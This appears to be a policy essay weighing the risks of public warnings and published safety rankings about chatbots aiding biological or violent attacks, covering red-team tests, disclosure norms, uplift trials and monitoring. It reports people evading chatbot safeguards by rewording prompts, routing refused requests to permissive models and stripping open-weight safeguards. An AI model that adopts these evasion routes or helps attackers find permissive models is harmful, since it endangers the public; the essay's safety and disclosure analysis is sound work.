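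The ratings rose for apocalyptic cults, some radical environmentalists and those on the extreme right who want society to collapse. They fell or stayed the same for most other groups, because COVID-19 had shown these groups how hard it would be to keep a contagious disease away from their own supporters. Ackerman and colleagues warn analysts against assuming that terrorists who see a terrible harm will want to copy it, because its scale deters many of them.

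These ratings are the judgement of three specialists, informed by databases that contain few cases. Only 38 of more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons. Ackerman and colleagues also allow that the effect on apocalyptic groups may come late, since such a group might look back at COVID-19 decades from now and take it as proof of what disease can do. A later review, *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, says more firmly that the pandemic increased violent groups' interest in bioterrorism, but its evidence is mostly about talk. Official bodies had warned that neo-Nazis were discussing the virus as a weapon, and manuals were circulating online, many "amateurish" and some plainly wrong. Both assessments could be right if interest rose among people who did not act on it.

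How much comfort this gives about AI warnings depends on why so few people acted. One explanation is that most attackers don't want to use disease, in which case a warning about chatbots gives them help that they have no use for. The record of trained biologists fits this explanation. As Transformer points out, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and attacks remain extremely rare. The coronavirus itself was also available to anyone who caught it. (It made a poor weapon, since it was spreading everywhere anyway, so the lack of serious attempts to use it proves less than it might seem to.)

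The other explanation is that some people did want to make a biological weapon but thought they couldn't. They would have had good reason to think so. According to United Nations and European Union work cited by GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, groups outside government need specialised expertise, controlled substances and proper facilities. COVID-19 showed how much damage a disease can do, but it did not suggest that making a weapon had become any easier. A warning that AI supplies the expertise concerns that difficulty, so it may matter more to someone whom the pandemic had already convinced of everything else. Because the first two pieces are widely known, the fourth is more dangerous for that person to learn.

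The groups whose ratings rose in *Going Viral* overlap heavily with the cults and nihilists who worry terrorism researchers most. There are so few of them that no survey of the public would detect a small change in what they believe.

### Which topics seem safe to discuss

In their guidance of May 2024, Bakerlee and Alexanian turn the saturation argument into a practical rule. They think it is "generally pretty safe" to discuss things that are already well known. To let newcomers to biosecurity talk without constant worry, they provide a list of examples, which they checked with experienced colleagues. Most of the examples are general ideas without the biology behind them. For instance, a discussion group may imagine a virus with a 99 per cent death rate and the contagiousness of measles, provided that nobody speculates about how it would work.

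For chatbots, they distinguish old weapons from new ones. The list includes the information language models can currently provide about the classic weapons, along with published methods of measuring this, but excludes information about models' ability to generate ideas for new weapons, because it could be hazardous. This was sensible in 2024. The classic weapons had been in history books for decades, whereas an idea for a new one would give attackers information that nobody had. Defenders might gain little from hearing it, because a newly found weakness in human biology is usually far harder to repair than one in software.

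Two years later the distinction is less clear, because a national newspaper has published part of what the exception was meant to keep quiet. Dance's New York Times report of April 2026, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, mentions a conversation in which a chatbot went beyond the classic weapons and proposed a novel toxin. By Bakerlee and Alexanian's test, the bare claim that chatbots can come up with new ideas is now well known, so repeating it adds less than it would have in 2024. There is still as much reason as ever to keep the ideas themselves private, since they have not become well known.

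The technology has also changed. Until recently, chatbots mostly explained existing knowledge, and designing something new required specialised programs that predict the structure of proteins or the effects of mutations. Outsiders found those programs hard to use. A writer for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in one of their databases and could make little sense of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer in early 2026 that he expected people to hand such work to AI agents, which would run the specialised programs and explain the results in plain language. When one assistant does both jobs, it is harder to separate a statement about what it knows of old weapons from a statement about what it could do with new ones. Experts told Transformer that even the most brilliant virologists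 probably could not yet make a pathogen to their own specifications with the models available then.

A statement about chatbots and classic biological weapons that seemed safe in 2024 can be just as familiar now but much more encouraging to an attacker, because current models are more capable. In May 2024, current models gave patchy help. By December 2025, OpenAI was describing its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

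Bakerlee and Alexanian distinguish between the general and the detailed for most of their list, and that distinction would probably have lasted better than one between old weapons and new. Their rule was also meant for discussion groups on a course. A topic that is safe among a dozen students may not be as safe in a headline that millions of people see, though the students are more likely to hear dangerous details.

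### Late learners and new models

Even when most people already know about a threat, the few who might carry it out may know much less. By 1999 the idea of biological weapons was decades old, yet al-Zawahiri still credited his enemies' warnings with drawing al-Qaeda's attention to it. He may have exaggerated, but al-Qaeda was one of the most determined terrorist organisations in the world and had every reason to look into the subject already. A survey of American newspaper readers in 1998 would have been a very misleading guide to what its leaders knew.

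The audience also changes. Suppose that there are 1,000 would-be attackers, that 900 already know the message, and that each warning reaches half of those who don't. The first warning informs 50 people, the second 25 and the third 12 or 13. Ten warnings together inform just under 100, and the later ones do almost nothing, as the saturation argument predicts. Now suppose that over the following year 200 people lose interest in violence and 200 others take their place, half of whom have not heard the message. The next warning informs 50 people again:

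200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50

All of these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on assuming that half of the newcomers don't already know. If AI and biological weapons are discussed everywhere, nearly all of them will. But someone who turned sixteen in 2026 was about ten when COVID-19 arrived and thirteen when the first warnings about chatbots appeared. The arrest in Montreal suggests that teenagers are part of this audience, and they may not have heard the earlier warnings.

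People can also know something without thinking about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 per cent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. If people can believe that and rarely think about it, they can also believe that chatbots might help with a biological weapon and rarely think about that. A warning would tell them nothing new, but it might draw their attention to the idea at a bad moment, which Bostrom calls an "attention hazard". This could happen even if a survey found k to be 99 per cent.

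Attention to an old claim can return quickly when somebody adds a new detail. The study of pandemic conversations found that mentions of "biological weapon" fell by 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2020, to 34,000, then rose to 110,000 in the fourth, above their second-quarter level. They rose partly because a new paper called the virus an "unrestricted bioweapon", though the claim that it was a bioweapon was already months old. About 16 per cent of the posts that called the virus a bioweapon referred to the paper's authors, so other things must have contributed to the rise, including influential conspiracy theorists. The people posting were arguing about where the virus came from, and there is no sign that they wanted to make one. Nobody seems to have published similar counts for AI and biological weapons, which would show whether interest jumps with each new model or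 each new warning.

AI companies provide new details more regularly than epidemiologists do, because they keep releasing new models. A would-be attacker who heard a warning in 2023, tried a chatbot and got a vague reply would have correctly concluded that it wasn't much use. Surveys would count that person as already knowing about AI and biological weapons. But their knowledge is out of date, because the chatbot has since been replaced several times, and a headline about its successor gives them a reason to try again.

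## Tests that reveal which chatbots help

A person who goes back to chatbots after reading that they have improved still has to pick one. Unlike a general warning, a published comparison can help with that choice, because it names systems and reports how readily each one answered dangerous questions.

How much a comparison is worth to an attacker depends on how long the search would take without it. Suppose that someone tries ten chatbots in random order until one helps, and that each chatbot either always helps or never does. If h of the ten would help, the average number of failed tries is:

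failed tries = (10 − h) ÷ (h + 1)

If eight of ten chatbots would help, an attacker who tries them in random order will fail about 0.2 times on average before finding one that does, so a list would save almost nothing. If only one would help, the average rises to 4.5 failures. Each failure takes time and, at a company that monitors its users, risks a ban or a call to the police. A list that names the one weak chatbot lets the attacker avoid these failures. Comparisons therefore become riskier to publish as chatbots get safer, which is a problem for people who publish them to make chatbots safer.

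### What the testers did and what they published

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published an investigation called *Killer Apps* on 11 March 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the testers opened accounts on ten popular chatbots as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. They posed as people planning violence, including school shootings, bombings and assassinations, and collected 720 answers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers.

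CCDH published scores for named chatbots. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports that several companies disputed the findings or said they had updated their products since the tests. Someone had evidently asked the companies for comment, but that falls far short of giving them time to fix the problems and then retesting the chatbots.

Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit in London, ran a broader pilot test, grading nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Its director, Adam Hadley (2026), describes the pilot in *Guardrails Under Test*. He treats the results as a minimum because each prompt was a single written question with no follow-up. To measure uplift, the testers used software to run equivalent web searches, then graded how much more the model provided than a competent person could have found in a similar time.

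About a third of the answers gave real help beyond an ordinary search. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time, and in another 15 per cent of answers they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. Other people had deliberately removed the safeguards from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. These two don't raise the total much. Even if all their compliant answers counted as real help, the other 25 models would still have given real help in a little over a quarter of their answers on average.

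DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) mistakes a third of answers for a third of chatbots, as do researchers at ICCT. The difference matters to anyone choosing a chatbot. Fifteen of the 27 models, more than half, gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials that went beyond public sources. Hadley does not give a separate figure for biology, and his example of the most detailed answers concerns explosives.

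In the article in the journal CTC Sentinel, Hadley named only the models that did best. But Tech Against Terrorism had already named the lowest-ranked ones in a press release on 1 July, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). Neither publication mentions notifying developers or fixing the models before the results came out, though the organisation offered to work with developers afterwards. It also reported broad patterns in what models refuse. These may be more useful to an attacker than the ranking because they apply to many systems, but developers need them for the same reason.

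In *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, Kitson (2026) reports that a larger run in October covered more than 130 systems and that 60 per cent failed. The October figure counts systems, whereas the July figure counts answers, so the increase doesn't mean that chatbots had become twice as helpful to terrorists.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, disclosed much less. In spring 2026 its staff secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) says the investigators randomly assigned each platform a bombing or an attack on the power grid, neither of which involves biology, and tested each platform once. Safeguards responded in every test, but the investigators got past them. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce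 plans that GAO judged feasible. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, the information was not new, but the platforms put it together in hours rather than weeks or months.

GAO listed the four products as a group and gave the individual results under the labels Platform A to Platform D. It withheld the rest to prevent misuse and shared its findings with the companies on request. In replies printed in GAO's report, the companies all said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. But Mascaro (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Anthropic also wrote that it could not verify the findings, and Google wrote that GAO had tested earlier models. An outsider cannot tell from these replies whether the weaknesses the investigators used still existed in November.

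The anonymous labels withheld very little from the public, because one attempt per platform, on two different tasks, could not support a ranking. They also gave limited protection, because all four platforms produced a plan and an attacker would not need to know which one was Platform A.

Only one of these disclosures was specifically about biology. In February 2025 Dario Amodei said on a podcast that a competitor's model had done badly when Anthropic tested whether it would give out hard-to-find information about biological weapons. He named the competitor, which releases open-weight models, but added that he did not think its models were dangerous in this way yet. That caveat made the remark less useful to an attacker. Amodei also had a commercial interest in the comparison, and listeners could not check it against a published method.

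| Disclosure | Systems named? | Makers told first? | Fixed before publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2025 | Yes, one competitor | Unknown | Unknown |
| CCDH and CNN, March 2026 | Yes, with scores | Apparently asked for comment; length of notice unknown | Several companies said they had made updates |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | Yes, the highest and lowest ranked | No notice mentioned | No repair mentioned |
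| GAO, November 2026 | As a group, without individual results | Yes | All four companies said they had improved safeguards |

None of the rankings is very precise. If CCDH divided its 720 answers evenly, each chatbot gave 72, and chance could move a score near 50% by about 12 percentage points either way. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, with about 90 answers per model, was only slightly more precise. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* also criticised the statistical rigour of *Killer Apps*. A large gap between two chatbots probably reflects a real difference, but a small one is weak evidence for a customer or an attacker choosing between them.

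### Why name the systems

Hadley argues for publishing test results because buyers can compare AI models on intelligence, speed and price within hours of a release, while developers mostly test safety in private, against their own standards, and need not publish what they find. If testers publish comparisons, other people can criticise their methods and credit the developers who have done the safety work. Some of the benefits depend on naming the products. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils can't use a finding that eight out of ten unnamed products helped a pretend attacker, and neither can a regulator deciding which company to question.

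Embarrassment may also push a company to act on a problem it already knows about. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety lead who left in 2024, told CNN that the companies would be well aware of the concerns in *Killer Apps*, but that this didn't mean they had invested in protections. If he is right, another private letter would probably achieve little.

It is harder to show that naming a company caused any particular repair. Companies update their chatbots constantly, and all four in GAO's test reported improvements even though GAO never published their individual results. A fair comparison would track how quickly companies fixed similar weaknesses, some reported privately and others published with the company's name. Nobody seems to have done this. Anonymous results can also attract political attention. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's investigation and will chair the Senate Homeland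 Security Committee from January, promised hearings because of GAO's results.

Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety programme, draws a different lesson from *Killer Apps*. One chatbot refused most of the requests, so effective safeguards must be technically possible, and a company whose chatbot helped cannot claim that nobody knows how to build them. This is a good argument, but it requires naming only the best performer, or no chatbot at all. Naming the best performer shows customers which chatbot to switch to and gives competitors an example to copy. It also tells an attacker which chatbot to avoid, but that shortens a search among ten systems only slightly and a search among 130 hardly at all.

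A ranking by willingness can also mislead an attacker, because a willing model may give bad answers. Hadley therefore wants testers to score a model's willingness to help separately from the quality of its help. His pilot covered models ranging from small ones to large flagships. The most willing model might give wrong answers that sound confident, and a novice in biology would have trouble noticing the errors.

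### Models that nobody can repair

When a company runs a chatbot on its own computers, public embarrassment can push it to strengthen the safeguards for every user, including any attackers, and the published weakness then goes out of date. With an open-weight model, nobody can recall or repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Naming a weak one may shame its developer into making a better successor, but attackers can still use the old one, and the published results show them that it is weak. This is the strongest objection to naming models, and it applies to most of those in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot.

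The objection is weaker for skilled attackers. Hadley thinks people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, and stripped versions circulate publicly. Someone who can get or make one would care little about how often the original refused and would want the most capable model, which ordinary performance rankings already show. A safety ranking of open-weight models mainly helps someone who can run a model but not alter it, or who doesn't know that stripped versions exist.

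Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own models' safeguards before release and publish the results. He also wants the sites that host models, and the companies that run them for customers, to take some responsibility. A tester who found a dangerous version could warn those businesses privately before naming it publicly. The hosts could then take it down and the companies could refuse to run it, though copies would remain on private computers.

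### Users who make their own comparisons

If attackers already know which systems are permissive, testers give away little by naming them. One finding in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse supports this view. A reseller of access to Claude took requests that Claude had refused and sent them to more permissive models. The reseller could have identified those models from a published test, but a business that handles customers' requests all day can see which models answer. Its customers did not have to compare models themselves.

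Extremists also share what they learn about chatbots. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein study online threats at Moonshot, an American organisation unrelated to the Chinese AI company. In a June 2026 analysis for the research network GNET, summarised by DW, they described Telegram channels where extremists discuss AI. They also saw extremists share prompts and links to conversations, work out together how to get the answers they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A newspaper's ranking of chatbots would add little to what extremists already share, and would probably be older than the latest advice in these channels.

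A person acting alone has no reseller and may not belong to such a channel, but may not compare chatbots either. *Killer Apps* cites Finnish court records describing a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT for nearly four months to research a stabbing before he injured three classmates in May 2025. The published account mentions no other chatbot, and the attack came ten months before CCDH published its scores.

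Published comparisons would therefore most help a would-be attacker who works alone, is refused by their usual chatbot, and is persistent enough to look for another. There may be few such people, but the nihilistic individuals who most worry terrorism researchers are more likely to fit that description than members of an organised group are.

### Telling the maker first

Computer security researchers faced much the same problem long before chatbots. The custom is to report a flaw privately to the program's maker and publish it after the maker has fixed it or a deadline has passed, often about 90 days later. The delay gives the maker time to protect its users, and the deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the report.

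Some AI companies already invite private reports. Amazon told the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, that it encourages "reputable researchers" to find and report security vulnerabilities, including in its AI products (Brennan Center, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic gave models to government researchers in the United States and Britain, who found previously unknown weaknesses, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. The companies then announced this work themselves.

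Testers can also publish the names of models while keeping the attacks private. The AI security company Gray Swan ran a contest with Britain's AI Security Institute in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. It published a ranking of named models but gave the full set of attacks only to the AI developers that co-sponsored the contest. About 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, so even an attacker who chose the weakest model would have failed more than nine times in ten with attempts of similar quality.

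The custom fits chatbots less well than ordinary software. A software patch usually closes a particular hole, and the maker can demonstrate that it has. A chatbot that now refuses the tester's exact question may still answer a similar one, so the tester has to try new questions before calling the weakness fixed. People running old copies of ordinary software also have good reason to install a patch, since they are usually the ones in danger, whereas someone running an old open-weight model may be an attacker who has good reason to avoid the update.

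The custom would still work well for chatbots that companies run themselves. Tech Against Terrorism could send each developer its results, set a deadline, test again with fresh questions and then publish both scores. Customers and regulators would learn which companies had been weak and how quickly they responded, while a would-be attacker would get a list of weaknesses that had mostly been fixed. A deadline achieves much less for open-weight models, so testers would probably do better to publish totals, name the models that held up well, and give the other results to developers and hosting sites.

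A deadline also protects against people who keep results secret for reasons unrelated to safety. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a US government exercise in which participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. Officials never published the completed report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

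## Whether attackers drawn to biology and chatbots become more dangerous

If a public warning leads a man to abandon a planned shooting and try to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, as critics fear, he may well become less dangerous. He would be replacing a method that often works with one that has nearly always failed. He could spend months on it before he gives up or the police find him, in which case the warning would have saved the people he would have shot.

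### The diversion argument

Bergen's comparison of the Orlando shooting with the anthrax letters supports this argument, since the untrained gunman killed almost ten times as many people as the expert's letters did. The case of Aum Shinrikyo also supports it. The cult had scientists and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, but its nerve gas killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway, and its biological weapons apparently killed nobody.

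The comparison probably makes guns look deadlier than they usually are, because most gunmen kill far fewer people than the one in Orlando did. The letters could also harm only those who came into contact with them or their contents, so they are a poor guide to a disease that spreads from person to person. A simple formula helps to separate these points:

change in expected deaths per diverted attacker = (chance of biological success × deaths) − (chance of conventional success × deaths)

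Expected deaths are an average over many attackers in the same position. Suppose that a conventional attack has a 0.3 chance of succeeding and kills 10 people if it does. Suppose also that a biological attack has a chance of only 0.001 but would kill 100,000. (These figures and the others in this calculation are invented.) Each diverted attacker then adds 97 expected deaths:

0.001 × 100,000 − 0.3 × 10 = 97

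If the chance of biological success is 0.00001, each diverted attacker means two fewer deaths:

0.00001 × 100,000 − 0.3 × 10 = −2

The break-even chance is 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. The next table shows how it changes with the size of a successful biological attack, compared with the same conventional attack.

| Chance of biological success | Kills 5 | Kills 10,000 | Kills 100,000 | Kills 1,000,000 |
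|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −3 | +7 | +97 | +997 |
| 0.0001 | −3 | −2 | +7 | +97 |
| 0.00001 | −3 | −2.9 | −2 | +7 |

If biological attackers could do no worse than the anthrax letters, drawing attackers to biology would save lives in every row of the table. It would increase deaths only if a successful attack were enormous, and even then nearly every diverted attacker would fail. If the chance of success is 0.001, 999 of every 1,000 diverted attackers fail, sparing three people each on average, and the remaining one kills 100,000.

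This makes the historical record much less reassuring than it looks. If a hundred attempts each had a 0.001 chance of success, all of them would fail about 90 per cent of the time, so we would expect a long run of failures whether the true chance was 0.001 or 0.00001. Whether diversion is good depends on which of those figures is right.

The diversion argument also assumes that the attacker gives up the gun for good. A man whose biological project fails may go back to his first plan, angrier and a few months older. If half of them do, diversion prevents only half as many conventional deaths, and the saving of two lives in the second example shrinks to half a life:

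0.00001 × 100,000 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = −0.5

The diversion argument also doesn't apply to people who would otherwise have attacked nobody. Their attempts at a biological attack prevent no conventional deaths, so they cannot lower the death toll, however unlikely they are to succeed. The argument is a good reply to the fear that warnings redirect terrorists who already have a workable plan, but not to the fear that warnings give a purpose to someone who had none. How many attempts warnings add in either way is a separate question.

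### What chatbots added in the laboratory

The analysis so far treats the chance of biological success as fixed, but according to the warnings, AI is raising it. The best evidence about beginners is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the full results of Active Site's trial with 153 novices. The participants really were novices, as the two groups averaged 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale that covers basic laboratory techniques.

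The trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together stand in for making a virus, without any dangerous organism. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that normally block such questions switched off. They also registered their plans in advance, which prevents them from choosing whichever measure gives an interesting result.

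Hong and colleagues report that 5.2 per cent of participants with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

But with only about nine finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real improvement. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site describes a positive trend, with the AI group more successful at 16 of 17 steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

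What a multiplier of 1.4 is worth depends on the chance it multiplies. It would raise a chance of 0.00001 to 0.000014, and diversion would still save lives in the earlier example. Even the top of the range, 2.62, would not quite reach the break-even point. Apply the same 1.4 to a chance of 0.001, though, and each diverted attacker adds 137 expected deaths instead of 97. (A result for one laboratory task need not carry over to a whole attack, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.)

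About one in fifteen beginners (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet, which suggests that the laboratory work is hard for novices but not out of reach. Unlike an attacker, they were given an equipped laboratory and materials, and they did not have to hide what they were doing. Completing the tasks also left them far from having a weapon.

The leading companies have replaced those models several times since, so the trial is much better evidence of what a novice could have done in the summer of 2025 than of what one could do now.

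### Newer models and harder questions

The gains are much larger in all-digital tests. When Zhang and colleagues gave such tests to novices, those with language models answered correctly a little over 17 per cent of the time, against about 5 per cent for those with only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which is higher than the ratio of the two percentages. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778.

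The exception was a set of long-form virology questions, on which novices with and without AI scored about the same (0.534 and 0.582). This is only one result out of eight, but it matters because an attacker needs more than a series of correct short answers.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review of the field, also finds large gains in digital work and small ones at the bench. It cites evidence that current models can guide a user accurately through a demanding virology procedure. Accurate guidance would help with one problem novices had in the earlier laboratory trials, where wrong answers from chatbots sometimes delayed them, but it would not give them manual skill or teach them to notice when something has gone wrong.

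Help with planning can still matter when the laboratory remains the main obstacle, because an attacker has to get through every stage. Suppose that the chance of producing a workable plan is 0.1, the chance of then managing the laboratory work is 0.01, and the chance that everything afterwards goes right is also 0.01:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

A chatbot that tripled the first figure without changing the others would triple the total, to 0.00003. That is the break-even point in the earlier example, so diverting an attacker to biology would no longer save lives on average. Amodei's guess that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success could therefore matter a good deal, even if the likelihood stays tiny. But a better plan makes no difference if the novice has no chance of succeeding in the laboratory.

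Anthropic now makes a stronger claim about its own products. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) states that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". It does not specify how skilled that actor would have to be.

### People who already know some biology

Skill probably matters a great deal, because a chatbot's answer is more useful to someone who can recognise a bad one, ask a sensible follow-up question and carry out the advice. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students in 2024, the biologists' accuracy improved by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the test is only weak evidence that skilled people benefit more.

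Later trials found that AI helped more. In 2025 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates did almost twice as well on a written virology exercise with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In its 2026 tests for Claude Mythos Preview, which involved 33 people, experts with AI scored 0.64 on average and those without it 0.37. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic tested its own models in both cases, but it had no obvious commercial reason to find them dangerous enough to need expensive safeguards, unless one accepts the charge that making models seem dangerous helps sell them.

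Nobody seems to have published a trial of how much AI helps experienced biologists in a real laboratory. This gap matters because they start much closer to success than novices do.

It also affects the diversion argument, because an average over all diverted attackers can depend on a handful of them. Take 999 novices with a 0.00001 chance of success and one trained biologist with a chance of 0.01, and keep the other invented figures. Each novice's change of plan saves two lives and the biologist's costs 997:

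999 × (−2) + 997 = −1,001

The warning has saved about a thousand lives on average. Now suppose that AI raises the biologist's chance to 0.05 and does nothing for the novices:

999 × (−2) + 4,997 = 2,999

If one diverted attacker in a thousand succeeds, that attack could kill more people than diverting the others saved. So the novice trials, however well run, cannot show that diverting attackers to biology is safe. The effect of a warning also depends on who reads it. A trained biologist is more likely than a novice to know already that disease can be a weapon, but may not know how much a current model could help with work outside their speciality.

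### How a chatbot can expose its user

An attacker who turns to a chatbot because of a public warning may get better advice than a library book would give. The attacker may also become much easier to catch, because the company that runs the chatbot can read the conversation.

Someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack can be exposed in stages, starting when an automated filter flags a question. Anthropic says that when a filter on Fable 5 detects a restricted biology request, it passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user still gets an answer but a less useful one. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. In August it narrowed the filter, which cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests, but it continued to restrict professional work that could be used for good or harm. After a filter flags someone, staff may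 review the account, ban the user or go to the police. If the police become involved, the stored messages may give them a dated record of what the person wanted to do.

A 2026 case in Brazil illustrates all of this, though biology was only a small part of it. *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a BBC report published by Teletica, says a 36-year-old farmer exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. The police say he described plans to kill his eight-year-old son and discussed attacks on schools, churches and police officers. Investigators say he also researched toxic substances, including ricin, and reworded his questions to get past ChatGPT's safeguards.

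OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, which told the state police. Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) quotes a police officer saying that the tip arrived on 16 June and that the messages gave 20 June as the date of the planned attack. The police arrested the man on 19 June as he left work. They say he had been using the chatbot as a kind of diary.

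The timing of the arrest does not prove that it prevented an attack. The man denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a machine. Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances at his property. He left custody on 13 August, after 54 days, because the investigation had fallen behind, and by mid-September nobody had charged him. He must accept electronic monitoring and stay away from the boy and his mother. Under Brazilian law, planning a crime is usually not enough for a conviction, so investigators were searching his phone for evidence that he had taken practical steps, such as contacting a hired killer.

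OpenAI gave the police the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, according to the fuller version of the BBC report in InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026). Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that a court would need the whole exchange, partly to see whether the chatbot had steered it. No one can tell from his messages alone whether ChatGPT told him anything useful about poisons.

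### Why a biological plot might not trigger a report

The threat to the boy brought in the police. Correio Braziliense's account of the tip mentions constant searches related to killing the son, and Fernandes thinks the case was reported because the intended victim was an identifiable child. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a similar case in Florida that August, in which a man told the chatbot whom he would kill and by when, and said he had bought three guns. OpenAI also reported him to the FBI.

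Someone at the start of a biological project would look different. OpenAI told the BBC that it may contact the police when it finds a credible and immediate threat to other people. A plot that needs months of laboratory work is not immediate until close to the end, and it may have no particular victim. The user may also never mention wanting to hurt anyone. This could help explain why OpenAI banned but did not report the people who had asked about biological weapons in 2025. After a ban, the person no longer gets the company's help, but they remain free and know that somebody was watching.

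Companies could report people earlier, but this would produce more false alarms. Fernandes warned that the police could end up investigating anyone whose words an AI system had interpreted as a threat. Reports of this kind are still rare, and the farmer's case was only the third in Brazil to begin with an alert from an AI system, according to the state police. There is room for more reports, but many of the people who ask a chatbot about pathogens are students, novelists or scientists. If companies reported all of them, the police would soon stop reading the reports.

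How much detection is enough depends on how much the chatbot helps. Let m be the number by which it multiplies an attacker's chance of success, and d the share of attackers whom the police stop because of what they told it. The two effects cancel when:

(1 − d) × m = 1

If m is 1.4, the central estimate from the novice trial, the police would have to stop about 29 per cent of these attackers to offset the chatbot's help. The figure rises to 67 per cent if m is 3 and 90 per cent if m is 10. Nobody has published an estimate of d. It may be quite high for a talkative amateur like the man in Brazil, and m also seems to be low for weak novices. A careful professional who passes off each question as ordinary research gets more help while revealing less. The scientists in Anthropic's September report exchanged thousands of messages before the company found them.

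So a warning that draws an incompetent and indiscreet attacker to ChatGPT or Claude may well make the public safer, even if it also draws that person to biology. The same would be true of some people who had planned to use a gun, since the farmer also wrote about buying one to shoot at the police.

### Models that nobody is watching

None of this protection applies to an open-weight model run on a person's own computer, because the developer doesn't see the conversations and has no records for the police to request. The police could still find conversations saved on the computer, but they would need some other reason to seize it.

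People who use an open-weight model through a website are an exception, because the business that runs the site could keep records and watch for misuse. This may cover many novices. The largest open-weight models need far more expensive hardware than most people own, so someone who insists on working in private usually has to settle for a smaller, weaker model.

For now, an attacker who wants privacy also has to use a less capable model, because the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months. If Anthropic is right that a model it sold in the summer of 2026 could provide significant uplift, an open-weight model with similar abilities could plausibly appear in 2027, unless its developers manage to keep dangerous biology out of it. People could then get the same help without anyone watching, and d would fall close to zero while m stayed the same.

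Warnings about monitoring could push attackers toward open models sooner. A company that advertises its filters and its contacts with the police may frighten off some attackers, but others may look for a model that nobody monitors. In 2026 open models still gave them weaker help, so publicity about monitoring probably did more good than harm. That balance will get worse as open models catch up with closed ones, especially in the case of skilled attackers, who are best able to run a large model themselves and have the most to gain from one.

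## What warnings have won from governments and companies

People usually defend public warnings by arguing that governments and companies ignore biological risks until somebody raises the alarm in public. Laws and orders are dated, so people can check which warnings came before them and sometimes which ones the drafters cited. The most dramatic warning of 2023 gives this defence little support, because it was given in private.

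### The box of test tubes

In spring 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a meeting of officials at the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). A chatbot had helped choose them. Casagrande told the officials that such tools could help terrorists identify dangerous agents and find materials.

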